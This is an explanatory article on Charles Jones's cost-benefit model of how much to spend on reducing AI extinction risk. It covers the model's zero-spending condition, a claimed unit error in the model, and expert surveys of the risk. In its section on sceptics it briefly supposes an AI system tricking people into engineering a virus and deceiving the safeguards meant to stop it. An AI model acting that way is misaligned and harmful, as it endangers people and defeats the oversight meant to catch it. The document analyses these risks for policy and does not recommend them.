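# What a recommendation to spend nothing on reducing AI risk means: negligible risk or ineffective mitigation

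## The spending question and the result of zero

Some economic models calculate how much a society should spend to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as a transport ministry might when deciding how many crash barriers to build. The result is a recommended level of *mitigation spending*, the share of national income spent each year on lowering the extinction risk. That share is several per cent for many plausible inputs and exactly zero for many others. It can be zero because the risk is tiny, or because the risk is substantial but spending would barely reduce it.

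The main example is a model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones solved the model for 10 million combinations of inputs, and the best amount to spend was zero in 33.1% of them.

### Four ideas from economics

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A cyclist with a 2% chance each year of losing a $1,000 bicycle to thieves has an expected loss of $20 a year. A lock that stopped all theft would save her $20 a year on average.

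The *value of a statistical life* is the sum policymakers assign to a small reduction in the risk of death, divided by that reduction. Suppose 10,000 drivers each pay $1,000 for an airbag that lowers the driver's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and the airbags save one life on average. Their choices imply a value of $10 million per statistical life, about the figure United States agencies use. The figure applies to small changes in risk, so using it doesn't require believing that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

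*Marginal* cost and benefit are the cost and benefit of one more unit. The first roll of attic insulation may save $90 a winter and the fifth only $5, so a sensible homeowner stops adding rolls when the next one would cost more than it saves, regardless of how much the earlier rolls save.

A *corner solution* is a best choice that is at the lowest level allowed. For sunscreen, that level is zero bottles. One shopper may buy none in December because the sun is weak, while another buys none in July because the shop's only bottles expired years ago. For both, the first bottle is not worth its price. A shopkeeper could not tell from sales alone why each bought nothing.

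### Jones's question

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to invest in making it less dangerous. In his 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, he had asked the prior question of how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. He admits that the spending question first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

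Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States, with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. People cut back their economic activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least as high as 0.3%, so a sacrifice of similar size might make sense. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In a model he built in 2020 with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

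The argument relies more on the value of a statistical life. A person whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects the person's whole remaining life of perhaps 40 years. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away and society spreads the cost over that time, Jones arrives at 5 to 10% of income a year. That figure doesn't account for how well the spending works, and doing so can lower it considerably.

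Jones calls the baseline calculation "selfish" because it counts only what living people would lose. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without considering the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

Both of Jones's benchmarks come from dangers unlike extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, points out that regulators apply the value of a statistical life to risks such as car and aeroplane safety. To apply it to extinction, Jones has to assume that the loss of all human life is exactly equal to the sum of the individual losses. People who pay for a safer car or stay home in a pandemic also keep much of the benefit for themselves, whereas a country that lowered the risk of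 extinction would protect everyone else too. Chevalier nonetheless accepts his central conclusion that society should invest significantly. She doubts how high the value of life should be, and that value helps to determine when the recommended spending is zero.

### The inputs

The model follows one typical person who divides her income between consumption and mitigation for a number of years. At the end of that period she faces a one-time risk of extinction, and if she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life. Each additional dollar spent on mitigation reduces the risk by less than the last, and some risk may remain however much she spends. The simulations vary five inputs.

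| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (δ0) | Probability of extinction with no mitigation spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Mitigable share (φ) | Fraction of the baseline risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of spending (ξ) | Fraction of the mitigable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a statistical life | Sum that policymakers use to value a small cut in the risk of death, divided by that cut | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
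| Risky period (T) | Years of spending before the risk is realised or passes | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

At the baseline values, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a tenth of GDP each year for ten years, or one full year's GDP in total, would remove half of that removable portion and lower the risk to 0.75%.

The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. The $10 million is an official figure, which Jones reduces to $7.5 million before discounting because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have only 30 left after a ten-year risky period. The 1% is lower than the estimates in the survey he cites. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about existential risk, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The whole simulated range of 0 to 2% is below those medians, and Jones describes it as relatively conservative.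 He cites no measurements for the share of the risk that can be mitigated or for the effectiveness of spending. For each, he takes a middle value and runs simulations across nearly the whole possible range.

### The results

At the baseline values, the best mitigation spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This spending removes two thirds of the mitigable risk and leaves a *remaining risk* (the probability of extinction after the recommended spending) of 0.67%.

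Jones then changed one input at a time. With half the baseline risk, the best share falls from 15.8% to 8.3%. It falls to 7.2% if effectiveness is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is mitigable. A risky period of 20 years lowers the annual share to 10.2%, because there are more years in which to spend. Greater effectiveness can also lower the best share. If effectiveness rises to 0.8, the share drops to 12.5%, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the risk reduction.

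None of these variations gives a result near zero. The zeros appear in the simulations, where all five inputs vary at once and every value within a range is equally likely. Those ranges include risks close to zero and mitigation that hardly works. Jones ran three versions of the simulation. The second adds modest altruism towards future people, which triples the value at stake. The third returns to the selfish view of the first but allows a baseline risk as high as 10%.

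| | Selfish, risk up to 2% | Modest altruism, risk up to 2% | Selfish, risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best spending levels | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP | 20.7% of GDP |
| Cases at zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Cases at 1% of GDP or more | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The 8.1% is an *average of the optima*, meaning that the best spending level is computed separately for each case, as if its inputs were known, and the results are then averaged. The best level is zero in a third of the cases, and the mean among the rest is about 12%. In the first version, the best level is above zero but below 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of cases, because it rises steeply once the first dollar is worth spending. A small change in an assumption can therefore move the best level for a case from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars.

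Jones's January 2025 draft and August slides have the same inputs and simulation results as the March working paper described above. In the January draft, Jones used a rough calculation with deliberately low numbers to argue that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", but in March Jones wrote that it "could be optimal".

The paper then became the closing chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). Jones repeats the working paper's figures in the chapter's abstract and changes only the risk's time horizon, from the next decade to the next "decade or two". Agrawal and colleagues give the baseline result as around 16% in their introduction, which is consistent with 15.8%. The 33.1% appears in the drafts and the slides, but not in the chapter's abstract or the editors' introduction.

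### Two wordings of what zero means

In a summary for general readers that the business school published in January 2026, Gilson (2026) reported that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of scenarios, meaning that the risk is negligible "or that our efforts would be ineffective". Jones's introduction instead joins the two conditions, attributing the cases without investment to low extinction risks "combined with an ineffective technology for reducing risk". But later in the same paper he writes that the risk may be very small "or that it is very hard to mitigate", and the August slides also use "or": "Little risk, or not much can be done".

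Under the "or" wording, either negligible risk or ineffective mitigation is enough to produce a recommendation of zero, while the "combined" wording requires both. Jones's worked examples support the "or" wording. Setting the risk to 0.1% and leaving the other baseline values unchanged gives zero, and so does a fivefold cut in either the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending.

But the "combined" wording covers cases that Gilson's sentence leaves out, where the recommendation is zero even though the risk is not negligible and mitigation is not ineffective. Halving the baseline risk to 0.5% still gives a recommendation of 8.3% of GDP, and lowering effectiveness to 0.2 still gives 7.2%, but with both changes Jones's formula gives zero. A 0.5% chance of extinction is hardly negligible, since it is higher than the death rate of the pandemic, and mitigation that removes a fifth of the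 mitigable risk for a year's GDP is weak but not useless.

The difference matters because the same recommendation can apply at very different levels of risk. The model gives zero spending if the baseline risk is 0.01%, and also if it is 2% but no amount of money can reduce it. The remaining risk is two hundred times as high in the second case. Someone who knew she was in the safer world could reasonably turn her attention elsewhere. In the more dangerous one, she would have reason to look for methods that work better, or to ask whether to build the technology at all. Jones's model doesn't address that last question because it assumes that AI will be developed. Jones does not break down the 33.1% by cause, so the figure doesn't show how many of the simulated zeros resemble either world.

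## The condition for spending nothing

In Jones's model, a recommendation of zero means that the first dollar of mitigation spending costs more than the risk it removes is worth. One inequality with five inputs determines whether this is true, and very different values of those inputs can lead to a recommendation of zero. The baseline result of 15.8% of GDP can also be checked by hand using the inequality, and it fails the check.

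### From the choice to the rule

The typical person in the model has an income *y*. She spends *x* of it on mitigation and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

The first term, u(c), is the utility she gets from consumption during the risky period. V is the utility of the rest of her life, and β is a discount factor that makes utility count for about 1% less with each year of delay. δ(x) is the probability of extinction when she spends *x*, so 1 − δ(x) is the probability that she survives to enjoy V.

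An extra dollar of mitigation takes a dollar away from consumption, which costs her u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and she values that reduction at −δ′(x) · β · V. She should keep spending until the cost of another dollar equals its benefit:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023) expresses this condition in dollars. (The date on the slides is presumably a mistake, since they discuss the 2025 paper.) Dividing both sides by β · V and rearranging gives 1/VSL = −δ′(x), where VSL is the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, the last dollar each person spends should lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. If the first dollar lowers it by less than that, they should spend nothing.

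How much the first dollar achieves depends on the shape of δ(x). Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

The first part, (1 − φ)δ0, is the risk that spending cannot remove. The second part is the mitigable risk, which shrinks by the same proportion with each additional dollar. N is the number of people, which Jones sets to 1, and α controls how fast the risk falls.

Few people have an intuition about α, so Jones works it out from the effectiveness of spending, ξ. He treats the whole risky period of T years as one unit of time with one unit of income, so a single year's GDP is 1/T. Spending that amount has to leave a fraction 1 − ξ of the mitigable risk:

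exp(−αN/T) = 1 − ξ, and therefore αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the baseline values of T = 10 and ξ = 0.5, αN is 6.93. Each year's worth of GDP then halves whatever mitigable risk is left, so a second year's worth would lower the total risk from 0.75% to 0.625%.

### The first-dollar return

At the point where nobody has yet spent anything, the curve's slope is αN · φ · δ0. Multiplying this by the value of surviving gives the *first-dollar return*, the value of the risk removed by the first unit of spending, divided by its cost:

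R = −T · ln(1 − ξ) · φ · δ0 · W

W is the discounted value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The official value of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million, which lowers the ratio to 135, and discounting over ten years lowers it to about 122.

If R is at or below 1, the model recommends zero. The combinations of inputs for which this happens make up the *zero region*. The baseline is well outside it:

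R = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.2

It's enough to check whether the first dollar is worth spending. Each later dollar removes slightly less risk and hurts slightly more to give up, because the person paying is slightly poorer. Jones uses a standard utility function in which someone who has given up 15.8% of her consumption feels the loss of another dollar about 1.4 times as keenly as before. This affects how much she should spend but not whether she should spend at all, since she has given up nothing when she considers the first dollar.

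When R is above 1, the best share of income solves

exp(αNx) = R · (1 − x)²

The baseline solution is 0.158, the published 15.8%. For small *x*, a good approximation is *x* ≈ ln R / (αN + 2), which gives 16.2% at the baseline.

The approximation also explains why the best spending is small but above zero in so few of the simulated cases. With the other inputs at their baseline values, R reaches 1 at a baseline risk of 0.24%. At a risk of 0.26%, R is 1.1 and the best spending is already about 1.1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion a year in the United States. Jones plots the combinations of inputs that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP and notes that a plot with the cutoff at zero "looks extremely similar".

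### Jones's shortcut

Jones explains the condition for spending nothing with a simpler formula that replaces −ln(1 − ξ) with ξ. R then becomes ξT multiplied by society's "willingness to pay" to remove all the mitigable risk, which is φ · δ0 · W, or about 0.6 of a year's GDP at the baseline. This approximation gives R = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, whereas the exact formula gives 4.2.

The gap arises because ξ describes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. Returns diminish, so the first dollar reduces risk more than the average dollar. The exact formula uses the first-dollar rate because that rate matters for deciding whether to spend anything. The first-dollar and average rates are almost the same when spending is ineffective (0.105 and 0.1 at ξ = 0.1), but they are 4.6 and 0.99 at ξ = 0.99, the top of the simulated range.

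The shortcut therefore always understates the return, and it can imply zero spending when the exact formula doesn't. At a baseline risk of 0.3%, with everything else unchanged, the shortcut gives a return of 0.9, which implies spending nothing. The exact return is 1.27, and the best spending is 2.7% of GDP. Jones's examples of zero spending hold under both formulas, and his table of results matches the exact formula.

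### Three cases with the same recommendation

The following cases all use a risky period of ten years and a value of life of $10 million.

| Case | Baseline risk (δ0) | Mitigable share (φ) | Effectiveness (ξ) | First-dollar return | Recommended spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | Zero | 0.1% |
| B | 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 | Zero | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.64 | Zero | 10% |

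In case A, mitigation works as well as it does in the baseline, but there is little risk to mitigate. Spending would become worthwhile if the risk rose to 0.24%.

Case B has the baseline risk but much weaker methods of reducing it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the probability of extinction only from 1% to 0.95%. Spending would become worthwhile if a year's GDP could remove about 15% of the mitigable risk instead of 10%.

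In case C, humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, which matches the higher of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Spending can affect only 5% of that risk, and only weakly. The first-dollar return is the same as in case B, because 5% of a 10% risk and 50% of a 1% risk are both 0.5%.

All three societies would spend nothing today, but better methods would affect their spending very differently. Suppose a discovery made all of the risk mitigable without changing how quickly money removes it. The model would still recommend zero in case A, with a return of 0.85, but it would recommend about 8% of GDP a year in case B and about 61% in case C. No actual society would give up 61% of its income for a decade, and the model's simple curves shouldn't be trusted that far from ordinary experience. Still, the example shows that the model can recommend spending nothing even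 when the risk is large.

### Why the budget does not reveal the risk

The baseline risk and the mitigable share enter the return R only as a product, φ · δ0. They enter the equation for positive spending only through R, so that equation also depends only on their product. Even someone who knows the recommended budget, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life can work out at most the product.

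The baseline recommendation of 15.8% implies a mitigable risk of 0.5%, which could equally be all of a 0.5% risk, half of a 1% risk or a twentieth of a 10% risk. The recommended spending removes two thirds of the mitigable risk in each case, leaving a total risk of 0.17%, 0.67% or 9.67% respectively.

Jones's table has a similar pair of cases. Halving the baseline risk or halving the value of a statistical life gives a budget of 8.3% of GDP, because the value of life is multiplied by the same product. The budget removes 43.8% of the mitigable risk in both cases. A reader can tell the two results apart only by the remaining risk, which Jones lists next to the budget and which is 0.39% in the first case and 0.78% in the second.

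Another example is a change in Jones's rough calculation of the minimum worth spending. In the March draft, he multiplies a risk of 1% by an elasticity of 0.01, meaning that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. He then multiplies by a value of life of 180 years' consumption, which gives 1.8%. In slides from July 2025, he instead uses a risk of 0.1% and an elasticity of 0.1. The result is still 1.8%, because the risk is ten times smaller but spending is ten times as effective.

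A recommended budget may not be enough to recover the inputs that produced it, which economists call a problem of *identification*. If the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the risky period are known, a positive budget determines the mitigable risk, though not the baseline risk and mitigable share separately. A budget of zero only limits the mitigable risk to a range, which runs from zero to about 0.12% when those three inputs are at their baseline values. It puts no upper limit on the baseline risk, because even if extinction were nearly certain, the recommended budget would be zero if spending could remove less than about a thousandth of the risk.

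A recommendation to spend nothing therefore contains less information than a positive figure. This would be true even if a government had set its budget exactly as Jones's model recommended, so it is even harder to infer beliefs about risk from budgets that governments set in other ways.

### Low spending and a cheap cure

Three rows of Jones's table show that the recommended budget first rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. A higher risk or a more valuable life, by contrast, always raises the budget.

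| Effectiveness (ξ) | Recommended spending | Share of mitigable risk removed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2% of GDP | 14.8% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% of GDP | 66.6% | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% of GDP | 86.7% | 0.57% |

As mitigation becomes more effective, the recommended budget first rises, because more spending becomes worthwhile, and then falls, because a smaller budget is enough. In the approximate solution, ln R / (αN + 2), effectiveness raises both the numerator and the denominator, but the logarithm in the numerator grows more and more slowly, so the fraction eventually shrinks. Recommended spending peaks at 15.9% of GDP when effectiveness is about 0.47, very close to Jones's middle value of 0.5.

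At an effectiveness of 0.99, the best budget falls to 6.9% of GDP, slightly less than at 0.2. But spending about 7% of GDP reduces the mitigable risk by 96% at the higher effectiveness and by only 15% at the lower. A low budget can therefore mean either that mitigation barely works or that it works so well that little spending is needed.

However, cheap mitigation cannot explain a recommendation to spend exactly nothing. The return on the first dollar rises with effectiveness, so better methods can shrink the budget but never remove the reason to spend that dollar. A reported zero may still be a very small budget rounded down. For example, a government that could eliminate a serious risk for a few million dollars would report spending 0.0% of GDP.

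### Counting every year of spending

The formula so far follows Jones's published calculation, but the baseline result looks wrong when the total cost and total benefit are put in the same unit. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By Jones's calculation, even removing all of the mitigable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. The recommended budget removes two thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so the typical person would pay almost four times as much as she gained.

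The same mismatch appears in dollars. GDP per person is about $85,000, so 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $7.5 million per life.

This check is new arithmetic on Jones's numbers, not a finding from the literature. Neither Chevalier's published comment nor Lashkari's slides raise the issue. Chevalier does count costs in full in her own example about asteroid defence, where she divides total spending over all years by the expected number of lives saved. Applying the same method to Jones's baseline gives about $40 million per life saved. The model treats GDP as equal to consumption, and using $56,000 instead of $85,000 for a year's income lowers the figure to about $27 million. Both figures are far above the model's assumed value of a life, $7.5 million.

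The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. When Jones calculates effectiveness, one unit is the income of the whole ten-year period, so a single year's GDP is 1/T. When he sets the value of life at 180, one unit is a single year's consumption. As a result, the budget gets credit for ten years of spending, while the ten years of lost consumption are counted as one year's.

To count every year, one can multiply the cost side of the original condition by T:

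T · u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

This divides the first-dollar return by T, and the T in Jones's formula cancels:

R = −ln(1 − ξ) · φ · δ0 · W

At the baseline values, R = 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 0.42, so the best amount to spend is zero rather than 15.8% of GDP.

A simpler version of the test uses only the baseline effect of spending one year's GDP on reducing the risk. In his August 2025 slides, Jones gives this effect as a cut in the risk from 1% to 0.75%. When W is 122, that cut is worth about 0.3 of a year's consumption, so a society that spent a whole year's income this way would get back less than a third of it. The first dollar returns more than the average dollar, but still only 42 cents.

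Reading the 15.8% as a single payment instead of an annual one does not save the result. The August slides support that reading by calling mitigation a "one-time investment", as does Lashkari's baseline budget of 0.16 × $86,000, which is 16% of one year's GDP per person. It would make the cost right but not the benefit, because a single payment of 15.8% of a year's GDP would remove about 10% of the mitigable risk, not the two thirds in Jones's table. That reduction is worth 0.06 of a year's GDP and costs 0.158. The first-dollar return is 0.42 on this reading too.

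The published formula also implies, oddly, that lengthening the risky period from 5 to 20 years raises the return on the first dollar from 2.6 to 5.1, even though a dollar removes the same amount of risk and people have fewer years of life left to protect when the risk arrives. A longer period lets society spread the cost, but that doesn't increase what the first dollar achieves. With every year counted, the return falls from 0.52 to 0.26.

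Jones takes the number of years into account in his introduction, but not in his model. His estimate in the introduction, 5 to 10% of income a year, is the most it would be worth paying to remove a 1% risk entirely. But under his model, the recommended spending is 15.8% a year to remove a third of that risk.

The issue goes back to Jones's January 2025 draft, which has the same footnote about units, and the July and August slides keep the same zero condition. The abstract of Jones's published chapter and Gilson's article (2026) give no sign that the results have changed, but they wouldn't show whether Jones defends the step in the chapter.

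Any defence of the way the model adds up costs would have to explain why ten years of sacrifice should count as one. The value of life would have to be ten times as high, or $100 million, to restore the 15.8%. Jones says that AI-driven growth could make future life more valuable than his baseline assumes, but he deliberately leaves most of that possibility out. If concern for future generations tripled the value at stake, the corrected return would be 1.27, and some spending would be worthwhile. These are arguments for different inputs, though, and they don't justify the way the model adds up costs.

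Counting every year still leaves an economic case for mitigation, but the case depends much more on the size of the risk. The next table keeps the mitigable share and the effectiveness of spending at 0.5, the value of life at $10 million and the risky period at ten years.

| Baseline risk | Best spending, published formula | Best spending, every year counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Zero |
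| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | Zero |
| 5% | 32.6% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | 39.5% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |

Over a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect on the budget as dividing the baseline risk by ten, which is why the 15.8% reappears at a risk of 10%.

Cases A, B and C remain at zero, with returns of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.06. Baseline risk and mitigable share still matter only through their product, and the budget still rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. But the zero region grows, so a corrected simulation would produce more zeros than the published 33.1%. With the inputs used in the table, the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile rises from 0.24% to 2.4%. That is above the range of 0 to 2% in Jones's main simulation, but below the survey medians of 5% and 10%. At these values, a person who accepts Jones's conservative range would spend nothing, while one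 who accepts the surveyed researchers' estimates would still spend at least 8% of GDP a year.

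## The first reading: the risk is too small to justify spending

With Jones's other inputs at their baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the baseline risk reaches 0.24% under his published formula, or 2.4% if we count every year of cost. Anyone who recommends spending nothing because the risk is negligible, as in case A, is claiming that the baseline risk is below one of these figures. Some prominent researchers think the risk is far lower than either. Most surveys of experts report higher numbers, but their questions differ from Jones's in important ways.

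### The case for a tiny risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from eleven well-known people. The lowest, below 0.01%, is from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. At that level, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero for almost any values of the other inputs. Even if all of the risk could be mitigated and spending a year's GDP removed 99% of it, the first dollar would return about 56 cents under the published formula.

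In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", which is a reason to think the risk is low. If she is right, the danger is small whether or not anyone spends money to reduce it.

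Other sceptics point to practical obstacles. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares engineering a deadly virus to building with Legos without instructions. He says the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and "if one piece is out of the place, the whole thing collapses". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies in the same article that an AI system could trick people into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. If Xing is right, any single attempt is likely to fail, but that is a much weaker claim than that the risk is below 0.24%.

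Ordinary institutions might also help keep the risk too small to justify spending. Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" for a popular version of this argument, in which people would have chances to step in before the harm became irreversible. An AI system trying to release an engineered virus might have to get past the company running it, the firm selling the DNA, the laboratory's staff and the public health service. All four have reasons to be careful that are unrelated to extinction. If each independently stopped 80% of attempts, only 0.16% would get past all four, which is below even the lower threshold.

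The 0.16% figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a system capable enough to deceive the company might also be capable enough to deceive everyone else. If there were a 5% chance that all four safeguards failed together for such a reason, the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 0.16% to just over 5%. The argument therefore depends more on whether one cause could defeat all the safeguards than on how many there are.

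Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the forecasts themselves. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", she told Scripps News. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who considers a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, concedes that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But this objection applies equally to low forecasts, since one of 0.01% is no easier to test than one of 10%.

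### What experts and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

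In the 2023 round, which Jones cites, the median answer to the same question was 5%. The doubling to 10% overstates how much opinion changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

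In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included the risk of extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38%, according to the tournament report by Ezra Karger and colleagues. When every year of cost is counted, the recommended spending in Jones's model would be above zero at the experts' figure and zero at the superforecasters'.

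A more recent study, by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In the study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so these estimates provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

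| Group | Asked | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median near 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
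| 272 Delphi participants | Late 2025 | Catastrophe | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Two other polls asked about concern rather than probability. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can worry mostly about disinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 7.8% found this not at all plausible and 30.4% found it very plausible.

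The forecasts run to 2100, but the baseline risky period in Jones's model is ten years. If the risk were the same every year until 2100, the tournament experts' 3% would be about 0.4% per decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% would be about 0.05%, both below the 2.4% threshold. But the risk is unlikely to be that even, because it depends on when people build very capable systems. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. If the danger arrives with those machines, much of the century's risk could fall within the 5 to 20 years that Jones simulates.

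### Why a forecast is not the baseline risk

Surveys rarely ask for δ0, the risk with no mitigation spending. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify how much safety work to assume, so respondents would naturally predict what will really happen, including the research, laws and precautions they expect. Someone who trusts engineers to solve the problem might answer 0.5% and still believe the world would be in serious danger if the engineers didn't try.

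The relationship between the two numbers is

forecast = δ0 · (1 − φ · s)

where s is the fraction of the mitigable risk that the forecaster expects mitigation to remove. Every row below is consistent with a forecast of 0.5%.

| Mitigable share (φ) | Fraction of mitigable risk removed (s) | Baseline risk (δ0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10% |

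Jones's baseline value for the mitigable share of the risk is 0.5. Half of the risk then remains whatever people do, so the risk without mitigation can be at most twice the forecast. The gap can be twentyfold only if the forecaster believes that nearly all of the risk is avoidable and that people will avoid it. Optimists about AI may well believe both, so the gap could be largest for the people whose low forecasts seem to support the first reading.

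LeCun's figure is harder to attribute to expected mitigation. If all of the risk were mitigable, spending would become worthwhile at a baseline risk of about 1.2%, counting every year of cost. A forecaster who believed the baseline risk was that high but still forecast 0.01% would have to expect mitigation to remove more than 99% of it. Mitchell's argument is also about the baseline risk, since she expects the systems themselves to care about human values.

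Converting a forecast into δ0 should remove only the effect of mitigation spending. That spending includes all safety work that people pay for because they fear an AI catastrophe, even if a private company pays for it. Ordinary policing, disease control and companies' reluctance to harm their customers would continue with a mitigation budget of zero, so their effect belongs in the baseline. The argument from ordinary institutions can therefore support the first reading.

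Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 0.5%, but would put it at 1% if society cancelled a safety programme that costs 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1% of one year's GDP in total. At Jones's values, lowering the risk by half a percentage point is worth about 61% of a year's GDP, so each dollar spent on the programme returns about $61 on average. Her 0.5% forecast doesn't justify a budget of zero, because it is based on the programme continuing.

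Some estimates come with conditions that bring them closer to δ0. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. That is one person's opinion, and his condition concerns policy more than spending. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes the MIT estimates as the risk if nobody introduces more safeguards, which still leaves existing safeguards in place. The Delphi participants also estimated each risk with cost-effective mitigation. A similar pair of questions about extinction would be more useful for Jones's model than another unconditional forecast.

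*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. The added word can't be credited with the whole difference, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years later.

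### Objections to the surveys

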